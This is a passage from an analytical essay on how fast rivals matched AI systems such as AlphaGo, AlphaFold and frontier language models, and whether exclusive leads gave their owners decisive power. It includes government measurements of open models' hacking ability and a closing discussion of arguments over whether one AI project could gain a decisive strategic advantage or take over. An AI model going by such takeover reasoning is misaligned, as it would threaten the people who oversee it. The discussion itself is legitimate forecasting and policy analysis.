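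A rival that learns of a project early can begin before the innovator has finished. Suppose a firm spends five years developing a product, and a rival hears about it after 15 months. If the rival takes 70% as long, the average that Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner found, it needs 42 months and will finish in month 57, three months before the innovator. This is an extreme case, since a rival can't copy design choices that the innovator hasn't made yet, but it shows how an innovator could lose most of its exclusive period before its product goes on sale.

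Citations give a slower estimate. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how long companies take to cite one another's work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. A company has to finish and publish its own work before it can cite another's, so these delays include much more than the time needed to hear about an idea.

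### Weapons and military secrecy

States have stronger reasons than companies to keep a lead secret, and their rivals have stronger reasons to catch up. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a US Air Force thesis, Brow (2017) estimates that states kept their advantage for about nine months with early-warning radar, under five years with atomic weapons and nearly twenty years with stealth aircraft.

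General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, expected the monopoly to last at least twenty years. He thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to repeat the work. In September 1945, scientists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, predicted that other countries could build one within a few years because it relied on principles already known worldwide. The Soviet test came 49 months after the American one.

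Espionage shortened this lag. According to Brow, Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in 1943 from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and by January 1945 the Soviet Union had at least two spies at Los Alamos. He thinks the Soviet Union would probably have succeeded without spies, but somewhat later. Britain also had help, having formally taken part in the American project before its own test in 1952 (Shulman 2011). France followed in 1960 and China in 1964, 15 and 19 years after the first American test. The first rival's lag can therefore be a poor guide to how long most rivals need.

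Brow puts the lag for the hydrogen bomb at nine months, but the Soviet device tested in August 1953 used a different design from the American one and was far less powerful. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb, the type the Americans had exploded in 1952, in November 1955, so the lag for the same type of bomb was about three years.

A table in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists when different states acquired nuclear weapons, satellites, long-range missiles and other strategic technologies. The second state was often close behind. The United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union did. It first put a person in space less than a month after the Soviet Union, but took another nine months to put one in orbit. The gap was longer for missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which the Soviet Union deployed about five years after the United States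 did.

Copying could explain few of the shortest lags, because a country can't build a rocket within a month of seeing another country launch one. The two countries had been working on the same problem in parallel. Some AI systems may also have been developed in parallel, particularly where several companies announce similar results within weeks of one another.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate. Their many parts affect one another, and much of the knowledge needed to make those parts work together is hard to write down and stays with experienced teams, so stolen plans are of limited use. They contrast imperial Germany, which quickly learned to build battleships that rivalled Britain's before the First World War, with China, which has had difficulty matching America's most advanced stealth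 fighter.

The history of stealth supports them. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it looks to the radar. Halving the cross-section therefore reduces the distance by only

1 − (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 16%

Designers have to reduce an aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000 to cut the distance at which radar can detect it to a tenth. Most aircraft designers in the early 1970s concluded that this wasn't worth the effort. The United States then kept its successful designs strictly secret, and China did not have a stealth fighter in service until 2017, 34 years after the first American stealth aircraft entered service.

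Brow dates the end of the advantage much earlier, to 2002, because by then China and Russia were developing ways to keep American forces at a distance. This measures how long the advantage lasted against capable rivals, even though none of them had copied it. It also lasted longer because the Soviet Union, which stealth was designed to defeat, had collapsed. A single long case with such an unusual cause isn't enough to estimate how long a typical modern weapon would stay exclusive.

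Radar is also a poor example of a lag, because Germany already had better radar sets than Britain in 1940. Britain's advantage was that it had connected its stations to a command system that sent fighters where they were needed. The nine months are Brow's estimate for the Battle of Britain, which historians usually date to less than four months. Both figures measure how long Britain benefited from better organisation.

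Gilli and Gilli's argument implies that a Go program should be easy to copy, because its design fits in a research paper. Weapons have to be manufactured as well as designed. The American atomic bomb project cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, and the United States still had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948. Even a country with a perfect design would have needed reactors, refined uranium or plutonium, and aircraft to deliver the bombs. By contrast, anyone who has trained a program can copy it in minutes.

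Other technologies took longer to copy partly because rivals had to build factories, so the shorter lags for AI don't show that its ideas are easier to discover or understand. Language models are a fairer comparison because they are also software.

### Open and closed language models

Language models are general-purpose, so a rival has to match them on many tasks at once. Most measurements of the lag compare closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with open models, whose weights anyone can download. These comparisons measure how long the public waits for a comparable model it can run itself. Other companies with closed models may have caught up much earlier.

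OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released the weights of a model of the same size, OPT-175B, to researchers 23 months later. Several companies had trained similarly large models by then but had not released the weights. Ben Cottier's 2022 study *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* concludes that limited access to computing power slowed GPT-3's spread the most, followed by a shortage of engineering expertise. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of programming for unusual machine-learning problems. Closed "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, and the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later.

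In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of calculations that randomly resampled the benchmark results. This test is lenient, because an open model that is probably worse can still pass. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

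The method also measures the lag from a later date than the other rows of the table do. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That was above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. On the stricter version of Epoch's test, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind, because the lag is counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Counted from GPT-5's release, as for the Go and chess programs, the lag was more than eight months. All these scores are uncertain by several points, so more tests could change either figure.

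Closed rivals were much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 153.7 on 11 December 2025, 23 days after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, so Google was alone at this level for less than a month. OpenAI can't have copied Google's model in three weeks, so it must have been developing its own for months.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the open models' lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

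Public benchmarks may understate the lag because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch's average, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. Private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside companies, whose versions can perform worse than the originals. Closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, which comparisons of released models can't include.

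The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks it had written itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. An earlier estimate in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was 4 to 8 months, but it used other organisations' data and was not limited to cyber.

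The new estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it did worse than a closed model seven months older, and that model was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks, though AISI treats this evidence as weaker because it has fewer long tests.

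AISI gave each model the same amount of text to work with, but the models differ in price. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with an open model, and many more with DeepSeek. More attempts would help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but not with steps it can't do at all.

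The narrower gap may not last. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model remained far behind the leading American models and could not solve the hardest levels of a test based on real flaws in the Chrome browser.

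## What did exclusive or early access bring its holders?

The value of a two-year lead depends on what its holder can do with the system in that time. Chess offers the closest thing to an experiment on this. Players in Western Europe could buy a small chess computer to play against from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had to wait until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to measure how much the computers helped players.

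### Chess computers in the West and the Soviet Union

Chess computers sold quickly in the West, with worldwide sales of about 1.4 million in 1981. No Soviet company made a competitive one, and from 1979 a Western embargo on electronics made foreign ones almost impossible to import. The first private Soviet clubs for chess computers opened in 1989.

Gaessler and Piezunka followed 19,285 tournament players in the two regions from 1970 to 2000. They couldn't simply compare Western and Soviet ratings after 1977, because the regions might have differed anyway, so they compared changes. In an invented example, if Western ratings rose by 30 points after 1977 and Soviet ratings by 19, the estimated effect would be the difference, 11 points. Their model makes this comparison for each player and year:

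rating = player's usual level + b × access + effect of age + effect of the year

The access variable is 0 for everyone before 1977 and becomes 1 for Western players in 1977 and for Soviet players in 1989. The estimated average effect of access, b, is 11 Elo points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 17. A player with an 11-point lead over an otherwise equal opponent has an expected score of 51.6%.

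The gain may have been larger than the ratings show. Elo ratings are relative, so if all Western players improved equally and played only one another, their ratings would not change. Games between the two regions avoid this problem, and in 93,306 of them, access raised a player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. For evenly matched players, that is a gain of about 21 Elo points if all the extra wins would otherwise have been draws, and about 42 if they would have been losses.

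The timing suggests that the machines caused the improvement. Western and Soviet players showed no systematic difference in progress before 1977. Western players then improved faster, and the difference disappeared after 1989. Analysing the two events separately gives similar estimates, 14 Elo for the years up to 1988 and 11 Elo for 1985 to 1995, which makes it less likely that the result comes only from the upheaval in the Soviet Union around 1989.

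Comparing players' games as White and as Black gives weaker evidence. Early chess computers always opened the same way as White, so people training against them mostly played White. In tournament games, Western players' moves improved more as White than as Black, but the difference could be due to chance.

Gaessler and Piezunka knew where players lived but not who used a chess computer, so the 11-point gain is an average over users and non-users. If half the Western players trained with a machine and the others gained nothing, the users gained about 22 points on average.

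Access to chess computers mainly helped players weaker than the best machine on sale. The machines of 1977 played no better than amateurs, and commercial models reached grandmaster level only later, so the top players had little to learn from them. Soviet players held the world championship for all twelve years when only the West had chess computers.

Players with fewer tournaments nearby also gained more, probably because they had fewer human opponents to practise with. But training against a machine left players slightly worse at exploiting opponents' mistakes. A serious mistake by the opponent raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access and by 30 for players with it. Machines seldom make such mistakes, so their users got less practice at taking advantage of them.

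Early access to chess computers brought a modest advantage that ended when the other side got them too. But these machines were weaker than the best humans, so the study can't show how much exclusive use of a superhuman program would have helped.

### Go professionals after 2017

Go professionals could soon train with programs stronger than themselves. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date this from February 2017, when Pascutto released a deep-learning version of Leela, the Go program he wrote before Leela Zero. They describe this version as better than the best professional. Their date may be too early, since ELF OpenGo's convincing record against top players came 15 months later.

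Choi and colleagues examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. For each move, they used Leela Zero to compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the best available move. If the best move gives 52% and the player's move gives 49%, the player has lost 3 percentage points.

Before February 2017, professional Go players lost an average of 2.47 points per move. Afterwards, they lost 0.756 fewer points per move, an improvement of about 30%. Tournaments ban computer help, so the players must have learned the better moves beforehand. An earlier program, Crazy Stone, was much weaker than professionals, and its release in 2015 brought no such improvement.

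Some of the learning may have come from game records, which players could study without a program. An online version of AlphaGo had beaten top professionals 60–0 around New Year 2017, weeks before the Leela release, and anyone could replay those games. The measure also gives players higher scores for choosing moves that Leela Zero rates highly. Since Leela Zero was far stronger than any human, most of those moves were probably better, but a player could also score well by memorising a few of its openings.

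Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found a similar change in a much longer record. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, they also used a superhuman program to judge moves, this time 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Decisions improved significantly after such programs arrived. Players also tried previously unseen moves more often, and the researchers found that these moves became associated with better decisions.

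If all players improve equally, none of them wins more games, so an advantage has to come from unequal access or use. The public programs were free, and Choi and colleagues had no data on who used them, so the researchers compared groups that probably used the programs to different degrees.

Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than older players. Their win rate against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019. After adjusting for other differences, Choi and colleagues estimate that younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. Between evenly matched players, that is about 17 Elo, similar to the effect of chess computers.

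Chinese and Korean Go professionals improved more than Japanese ones. Japan had hosted no AlphaGo match, and an expert told Choi and colleagues that people there regard the game as an art form, which may have slowed adoption.

Professionals at every skill level improved, but the weakest improved slightly more, so the gap between strong and weak players narrowed. The chess computers of the 1980s, by contrast, had not helped players who were stronger than the machines.

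The younger players' advantage lasted at least until the data ended in 2019, almost three years after the release. Older players could download the same programs, so equal access alone did not remove the advantage. Younger players may have trusted the programs more or learned from them faster.

A team with private access to a stronger program, such as Tencent's FineArt, might have gained more. The averages can't show whether it did, because they combine players who had private programs with players who had only public ones. But South Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero, which its rivals could also download. Shin Jin-seo, one of the four professionals who lost to ELF OpenGo, had used Go programs since 2017 and was ranked first in the world in 2020. He was already among the best in 2018, so we can't tell from his rise how much the programs helped.

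Once everyone studies the same program, its openings stop surprising opponents. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked at the first eight moves of nearly 70,000 games and found that professionals significantly changed which sequences they played. The paper links the programs to a loss of diversity, whereas Shin and colleagues found more novelty. Both findings can be true if players abandon old openings and then settle on the same new ones.

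Using an engine during play changes which skills matter. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same people in ordinary chess, in "centaur" chess, where a human and an engine play as a team, and in tournaments between engines. Using engines made players' traditional skills obsolete as a source of advantage. So a strong player could gain from being the only one with an engine, then lose the advantage those skills had given them once everyone had one.

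### What DeepMind gained from Go, chess and AlphaFold 2

DeepMind did not sell AlphaGo or AlphaZero, and there was little money to win by playing. The largest Go prizes Choi and colleagues mention are between $400,000 and $450,000. Even forty such prizes a year would total at most $18 million, and the tournaments are for humans. Selling chess programs to the public had been a better business. According to Gaessler and Piezunka, chess computer companies' sales first passed $100 million in 1982, although the market had fallen to about $45 million a year by 1989.

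AlphaGo made DeepMind famous, especially in East Asia. On Google's 0-to-100 scale of search interest, AlphaGo scored 100 in China and 92 in South Korea, though only 4 in Japan. This fame probably helped DeepMind hire researchers, but that effect is hard to separate from the attraction of Google's salaries and computers. DeepMind earned most of its income from research for other parts of Alphabet, so its revenue doesn't show what the game programs were worth.

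DeepMind presented the release of AlphaFold 2 as a way to let scientists everywhere use it in their own research. The company also benefited. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its researcher John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. They would have been much less likely to win if other biologists had never been able to check or use it. This shows that an owner can benefit from giving a system away, though it doesn't establish that DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 for the prestige.

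Alphabet also kept the team that had built AlphaFold 2. In November 2021, four months after the release, it launched Isomorphic Labs, with Hassabis as chief executive of both Isomorphic and DeepMind. Rivals could download AlphaFold 2, but Isomorphic could also draw on DeepMind's experience for the next system. By the time the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared in May 2024, Isomorphic had two drug companies as paying partners.

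### What Isomorphic Labs has been promised and paid

Isomorphic is the clearest current case of a company trying to profit from a system it keeps to itself. Partners pay it to look for drugs against targets they choose, and it also develops its own drugs for cancer and immune diseases.

Eli Lilly and Novartis signed the first agreements with Isomorphic Labs in January 2024. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports upfront payments of $45 million from Lilly and $37.5 million from Novartis. According to The Pharma Letter, Lilly could pay up to $1.7 billion more, but only if the work reaches agreed goals. Lilly's upfront payment is less than 3% of the possible total.

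Novartis added up to three research programmes to its partnership with Isomorphic in February 2025, on the original financial terms. By then, other groups had released several copies of AlphaFold 3, two of which allowed commercial use. Novartis evidently still valued Isomorphic's services, though it was also paying for the company's chemists and any private improvements to the software. Johnson & Johnson became the third partner in January 2026, on undisclosed terms.

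Investors have given Isomorphic far more money than its partners are known to have paid. The company raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said that its drug design engine had already identified viable candidates with "unprecedented speed" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Six months later the company announced another $5 billion (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*).

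| Result by mid-November 2026 | Amount | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known upfront payments from partners | $82.5 million | The signed agreements |
| Possible further payments from Lilly | Up to $1.7 billion | Success in research and development |
| Payments from Johnson & Johnson | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Money raised from investors | $7.7 billion | Investors' expectations |
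| Drugs in human trials | None | – |
| Approved medicines | None | – |

Isomorphic Labs has raised more than 90 times as much from investors as it is known to have received in upfront payments. The investors' money is not income from the system, because it bought shares that will bring a profit only if the company becomes more valuable. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) puts the company's value at an estimated $50 billion, but Isomorphic declined to disclose the figure.

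The funding gives Isomorphic Labs an advantage that rivals can't get by copying its program. The company plans to spend part of the $5 billion on facilities and staff for clinical trials, the kind of complementary assets that established drug companies already own. Investors provided the money four months after OpenDDE approached IsoDDE's reported accuracy on antibodies, so the prospect of partial copies did not deter them. They may expect IsoDDE to stay ahead on small molecules, or they may value the company's staff, partners and drug candidates more than the program.

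Isomorphic Labs has been slower to develop a medicine than it predicted. Hassabis had said that its drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (CNA, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*). In May, Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) still gave the new date.

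According to The Pharma Letter, several candidates have reached the laboratory and animal studies that American regulators require before a company can test a drug on people. The November announcement claimed positive preclinical results, both in Isomorphic's own projects and with partners. It included no data, did not name the first drug to be tested and gave no date for the first dose. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so the hardest tests would still be ahead even if trials began by the end of 2026.

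The Medallion fund can turn a good prediction into profit as soon as it trades, but a drug company usually has to wait about ten years. Rivals needed 21 to 28 months to match AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, much less time than it takes to develop a drug. Isomorphic could still gain from a short lead if it finds valuable molecules first and patents them. A patent lasts about 20 years from the application, and a rival with an equally good program would still need a different molecule. Only tests in people will make it clearer whether Isomorphic has found such molecules.

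## Was fast copying the reason superiority seldom became a decisive edge?

Rivals matched most of DeepMind's game and protein systems within about two years, and DeepMind gained no lasting power over those rivals. This doesn't prove that copying was the reason. A better test is to examine owners whose systems went unmatched for longer, and systems that do something more valuable than play a game.

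### Four explanations and what each predicts

Besides fast copying and tasks that offer little power, two other explanations are possible. A system may be valuable, but a shortage of something else, such as clinical trials, limits the gains. Most of the money should then go to whoever controls the scarce resource. The owner may also have given away its advantage by publishing. In that case copying did end the lead, but owners that kept similar systems secret should have done better.

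| Explanation | If the owner stays alone for many years | If rivals catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals caught up too soon | It gains a growing hold over them | It loses most of its advantage |
| The task offers little power | It gains little | It loses little |
| Something else is scarce | It gains a lot only if it can get the scarce resource | It keeps its advantage if it has the scarce resource |
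| The owner chose to publish | It gains more than similar owners that published | It could have delayed this by staying silent |

The economist David Teece developed the argument about scarce resources in his 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation*. He asked why inventors often earn less from a new product than imitators do. He argued that who profits depends on how easy the product is to imitate and who owns the complementary assets. Some of these assets are generic, such as a factory that anyone can hire. Others are specialised, and an inventor without them may be unable to get them on good terms.

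One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner in 1979. But hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI was not set up to provide. Within six years of the American launch, EMI had lost its lead to competitors including General Electric, and two years later it had left the business.

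Copying and scarce resources can together shift profit away from a program's owner. Suppose a prediction program and a clinical-trial organisation can earn $100 million together and nothing alone. If one company has the program and five can run trials, the program's owner can make the five bid against one another and keep most of the money. If five companies have equally good programs and only one can run trials, most of the same $100 million goes to the company that runs the trials.

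On this reasoning, copies of AlphaFold 3 should have weakened Isomorphic's position with drug companies. The one visible test shows no sign of this, since Novartis extended its partnership on unchanged terms. But those terms also covered the work of Isomorphic's chemists, so the software may have become cheaper without changing the overall price.

### Do owners give away the systems that matter least?

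Causation could also run the other way, with a system's low value leading to fast copying. Suppose only five of ten systems could bring their owners power. The owners keep those five secret and publish the rest, which rivals then copy. Only the uncopied systems would bring power, so copying would appear to have prevented the others from doing so, even though they never could have.

AlphaFold fits this pattern, since DeepMind and Isomorphic released less of each new system after Alphabet set up a company to profit from them. Renaissance Technologies and the British government, whose systems were immediately useful to them, published almost nothing for decades.

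Owners tend to keep valuable systems private, but there are exceptions. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2, which was very useful to biologists, while OpenAI kept the weights of OpenAI Five, which had no obvious use outside Dota 2. Because value still affects what owners release, a fair test of copying has to compare systems whose tasks are about equally valuable.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts eight systems by how long the first owner had no rival with a comparable system and by how directly the task brings in money or military advantage.

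| What success at the task brings | Lead ended within three years | Lead lasted longer, or no known match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little money or force | AlphaGo Zero (Go), AlphaZero (chess) | Deep Blue (chess), OpenAI Five (Dota 2) |
| Money, after years of further work | AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 | No cases |
| Money or military advantage, almost at once | No cases | Medallion (trading), Colossus (codebreaking) |

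No cell in the table has more than two cases, and two cells are empty. DeepMind built all four systems in the middle column, so its unusual openness could explain every short lead. The table leaves out poker programs because nobody knows how many secret copies exist, and AlphaStar and DeepNash because they were not clearly better than the best humans.

IBM's and OpenAI's game programs went unmatched for more than five years, but neither company gained any power over its rivals from them. If copying had been the main obstacle to a decisive edge, both companies should have gained much more from their programs than DeepMind did from its own.

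IBM and OpenAI were free to keep using their programs, but IBM retired its chess program after one match and OpenAI retired its Dota 2 program after a few days of public games. They would hardly have done so if they could have turned the programs into lasting power. Because they stopped so soon, though, they never tested what long exclusive use would bring.

Stockfish has kept its lead even though anyone can copy it freely, and six years at the top have given its developers no power outside chess. Superiority at games brought no wider power whether rivals copied quickly or slowly, as we would expect if the task itself offered little power.

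The sorting covers trained programs and applies less to training methods. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, and DeepMind might have found a more valuable use for it if no other group had had it. DeepMind published the method, so nobody can know what it would have gained by keeping it secret.

The Medallion trading fund is the best evidence that being the only one with a method can be profitable. A rival with the same one would have reduced the fund's returns, but no one is known to have copied the method.

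Even so, 38 years without a known match did not let Renaissance take over finance. At the fund's average return of 66% a year before fees, money would grow about four-million-fold in 30 years:

1.66³⁰ ≈ 4 million

If Renaissance could have kept all its profits in the Medallion fund and kept earning that rate, $25 million would have become $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. The fund evidently couldn't grow like that. Large trades move prices against the trader, and Renaissance's bigger funds earned lower returns. Medallion made its owners rich, but the amount of money it could trade profitably limited their power.

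A long head start can be of little use by itself. Colossus stayed secret for thirty years, but Britain could use it in the war for only fifteen months.

The protein systems AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are harder to interpret because no similar system stayed exclusive for long. Isomorphic's IsoDDE might do so for small molecules, on which no open program has publicly matched it. If Isomorphic stays ahead there for years and still gains little, copying will look less important. If it gains a growing share of the drug business, there will be a stronger case that copying held back the earlier systems.

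None of the narrow AI systems gave its owner an almost immediate advantage, in money or in battle, that collapsed when rivals copied the system. Such a case would be the most informative, because copying would be the likely cause of the collapse.

The atomic bomb fits this explanation better, since copying may well have prevented a decisive edge there. The bomb was militarily useful at once, and the Soviet Union matched it after 49 months, while the American stockpile was still fairly small. But the United States might not have used a longer monopoly to dominate its rival, and a bomb is very different from a typical narrow AI program.

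### How long must a lead last?

A short exclusive period matters only if the owner needed more time. Let L be the exclusive period, and let C be the time the owner needs to turn its lead into an advantage that would survive copying. Copying can explain a missing edge only if two things are true:

- L is shorter than C.
- The owner would have gained the edge if it had stayed alone for at least C.

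A board game doesn't meet the second condition. A superhuman Go program could win from its first day, so its owner wouldn't need to wait, but it could win little. Even if tournaments admitted machines, prizes of $18 million a year would add up to only $360 million over twenty years. Whether rivals catch up after seven months or twenty years therefore makes almost no difference to the owner's power.

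For a drug programme, the first condition seems easy to meet. A drug usually takes ten years, and AlphaFold 3's lead of 21 to 28 months on antibodies covered only 18–23% of that time. A five-month lead would cover about 4%.

But the owner mainly needs the best program at the start, to find a molecule it can patent. If finding and patenting a promising molecule takes 18 months, then C is 18 months for that drug, so a lead like AlphaFold 3's would be long enough, but a five-month lead would be too short.

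The gain also depends on how many programmes the owner can afford. In an invented example, one programme in twenty produces an approved medicine, and the owner can patent each programme's molecule soon after the programme starts. The table shows how many approved medicines the owner could expect from programmes begun during its exclusive period.

| New programmes per year | 28 months alone | Ten years alone |
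| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 15 |

An owner with a small budget would gain little from a 28-month lead and only somewhat more from a ten-year lead. A large company with a 28-month lead would do better than the small owner with ten years. Copying reduces the gain for both, but the difference between them comes from money, laboratories and trials. Isomorphic's plan to build its own clinical-trial operation may therefore matter as much to its future as its software lead.

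Copying also can't be the reason AlphaFold 2 has not yet given DeepMind an edge in medicine, because a drug programme started when DeepMind showed its results in 2020 would normally finish around 2030, even if nobody had copied anything. Copying may still reduce what DeepMind eventually earns, but we can't see that effect yet.

### Leaks and leads in general AI

Some people expect more general AI systems to give their owners a decisive edge, and others expect rivals to prevent that. The narrow cases provide evidence on several of their arguments, but rarely enough to settle them.

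In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that one project is unlikely to suddenly overtake the rest of the world. He expected progress to come from many modest innovations spread across many groups. These innovations leak, and groups also trade with one another, so a project that tries to do everything alone gives up most of what the others discover.

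The game and protein systems fit Hanson's view of how knowledge spreads. But rivals learned most of what they used from papers and released programs, not from leaks. Owners who tried hard to keep a secret had mixed success. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project, while Medallion's method has apparently stayed inside the firm. None of these cases shows whether leaks could let rivals keep up with an AI system that was rapidly improving itself.

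Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that quite a short lead could be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, started from the suggestion that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had an advantage of about 400 Elo over the entire world of 1910, which corresponds to an expected score of 91%. If progress speeds up, the necessary lead shrinks in proportion:

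30 years / 10 = 3 years

30 years / 100 = 0.3 years, or about 4 months

Kokotajlo thought one project could keep such a lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones. Investors or a parent company could pay its costs, so it wouldn't have to sell anything that rivals might copy. He saw at least a 30% chance that one project or AI in such a world would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

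He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that in this argument he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is one year ahead. If general progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and catches up in about five weeks. The leader would then need 1,000 such ideas to stay a year ahead.

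Kokotajlo compares the two projects to cars entering a motorway. If both accelerate in the same way and one starts three seconds earlier, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Public discoveries act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the leader's own engine matters less and the gap in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

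He still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if a project could keep it. He also thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. He quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher who had been sceptical, as agreeing that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, so the two disagreed mainly about companies.

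The narrow cases support Kokotajlo's premise that leads of this length are common. They didn't lead to world domination, but this doesn't refute him, because his claim is about general technology in a world changing much faster.

The protein systems also give some support to his correction. IsoDDE's measured lead on antibodies was much shorter than AlphaFold 3's, and IsoDDE's rivals had more public work to build on. This is only one comparison, and IsoDDE's true lead may have been longer.

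### Limits outside the program

Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* that superiority at a task may bring little power even without copying. They distinguish short-term tasks, such as designing a bridge, from long-term strategy, such as leading a company for a decade. Skill helps a lot with short-term tasks because someone can check the result. Over longer periods, the world becomes so unpredictable that a brilliant planner does little better than a competent one, much as the best weather models lose their advantage when they forecast too far ahead.

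Barak and Edelman also argue that a long-term AI strategist would compete with people who use AI engineers and advisers, rather than with unaided humans. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI staff, and another that AI runs entirely. They expect the second to have little advantage, if any.

Training for long-term strategy is hard too. A program that gets feedback only at the end of a long sequence of actions may reach a dead end before it learns anything. If each step has a 1% chance of ending the attempt, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000. AlphaZero avoided much of this difficulty because chess allows few moves at each turn and because, unlike a company, it could return to an earlier position and try a different move.

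Some of Barak and Edelman's evidence is weak. They point out that Swedish chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average on army tests of cognitive skill, while doctors scored 1.2 above. This shows whom companies choose as leaders, not how much better a company would do under a more intelligent one. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would probably hire cleverer ones if it helped. One reader of their essay objected that an AI system needs to be far better than humans at only one kind of strategy, so showing that most strategies have diminishing returns isn't enough.

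Barak and Edelman also cite Stockfish as a program that beats AlphaZero-style engines without reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaZero. That was a fair description of Stockfish's first neural network. But by the time they wrote, the engine also trained on Leela's evaluations, so its strength depended partly on reinforcement learning, which they suggested might be unnecessary.

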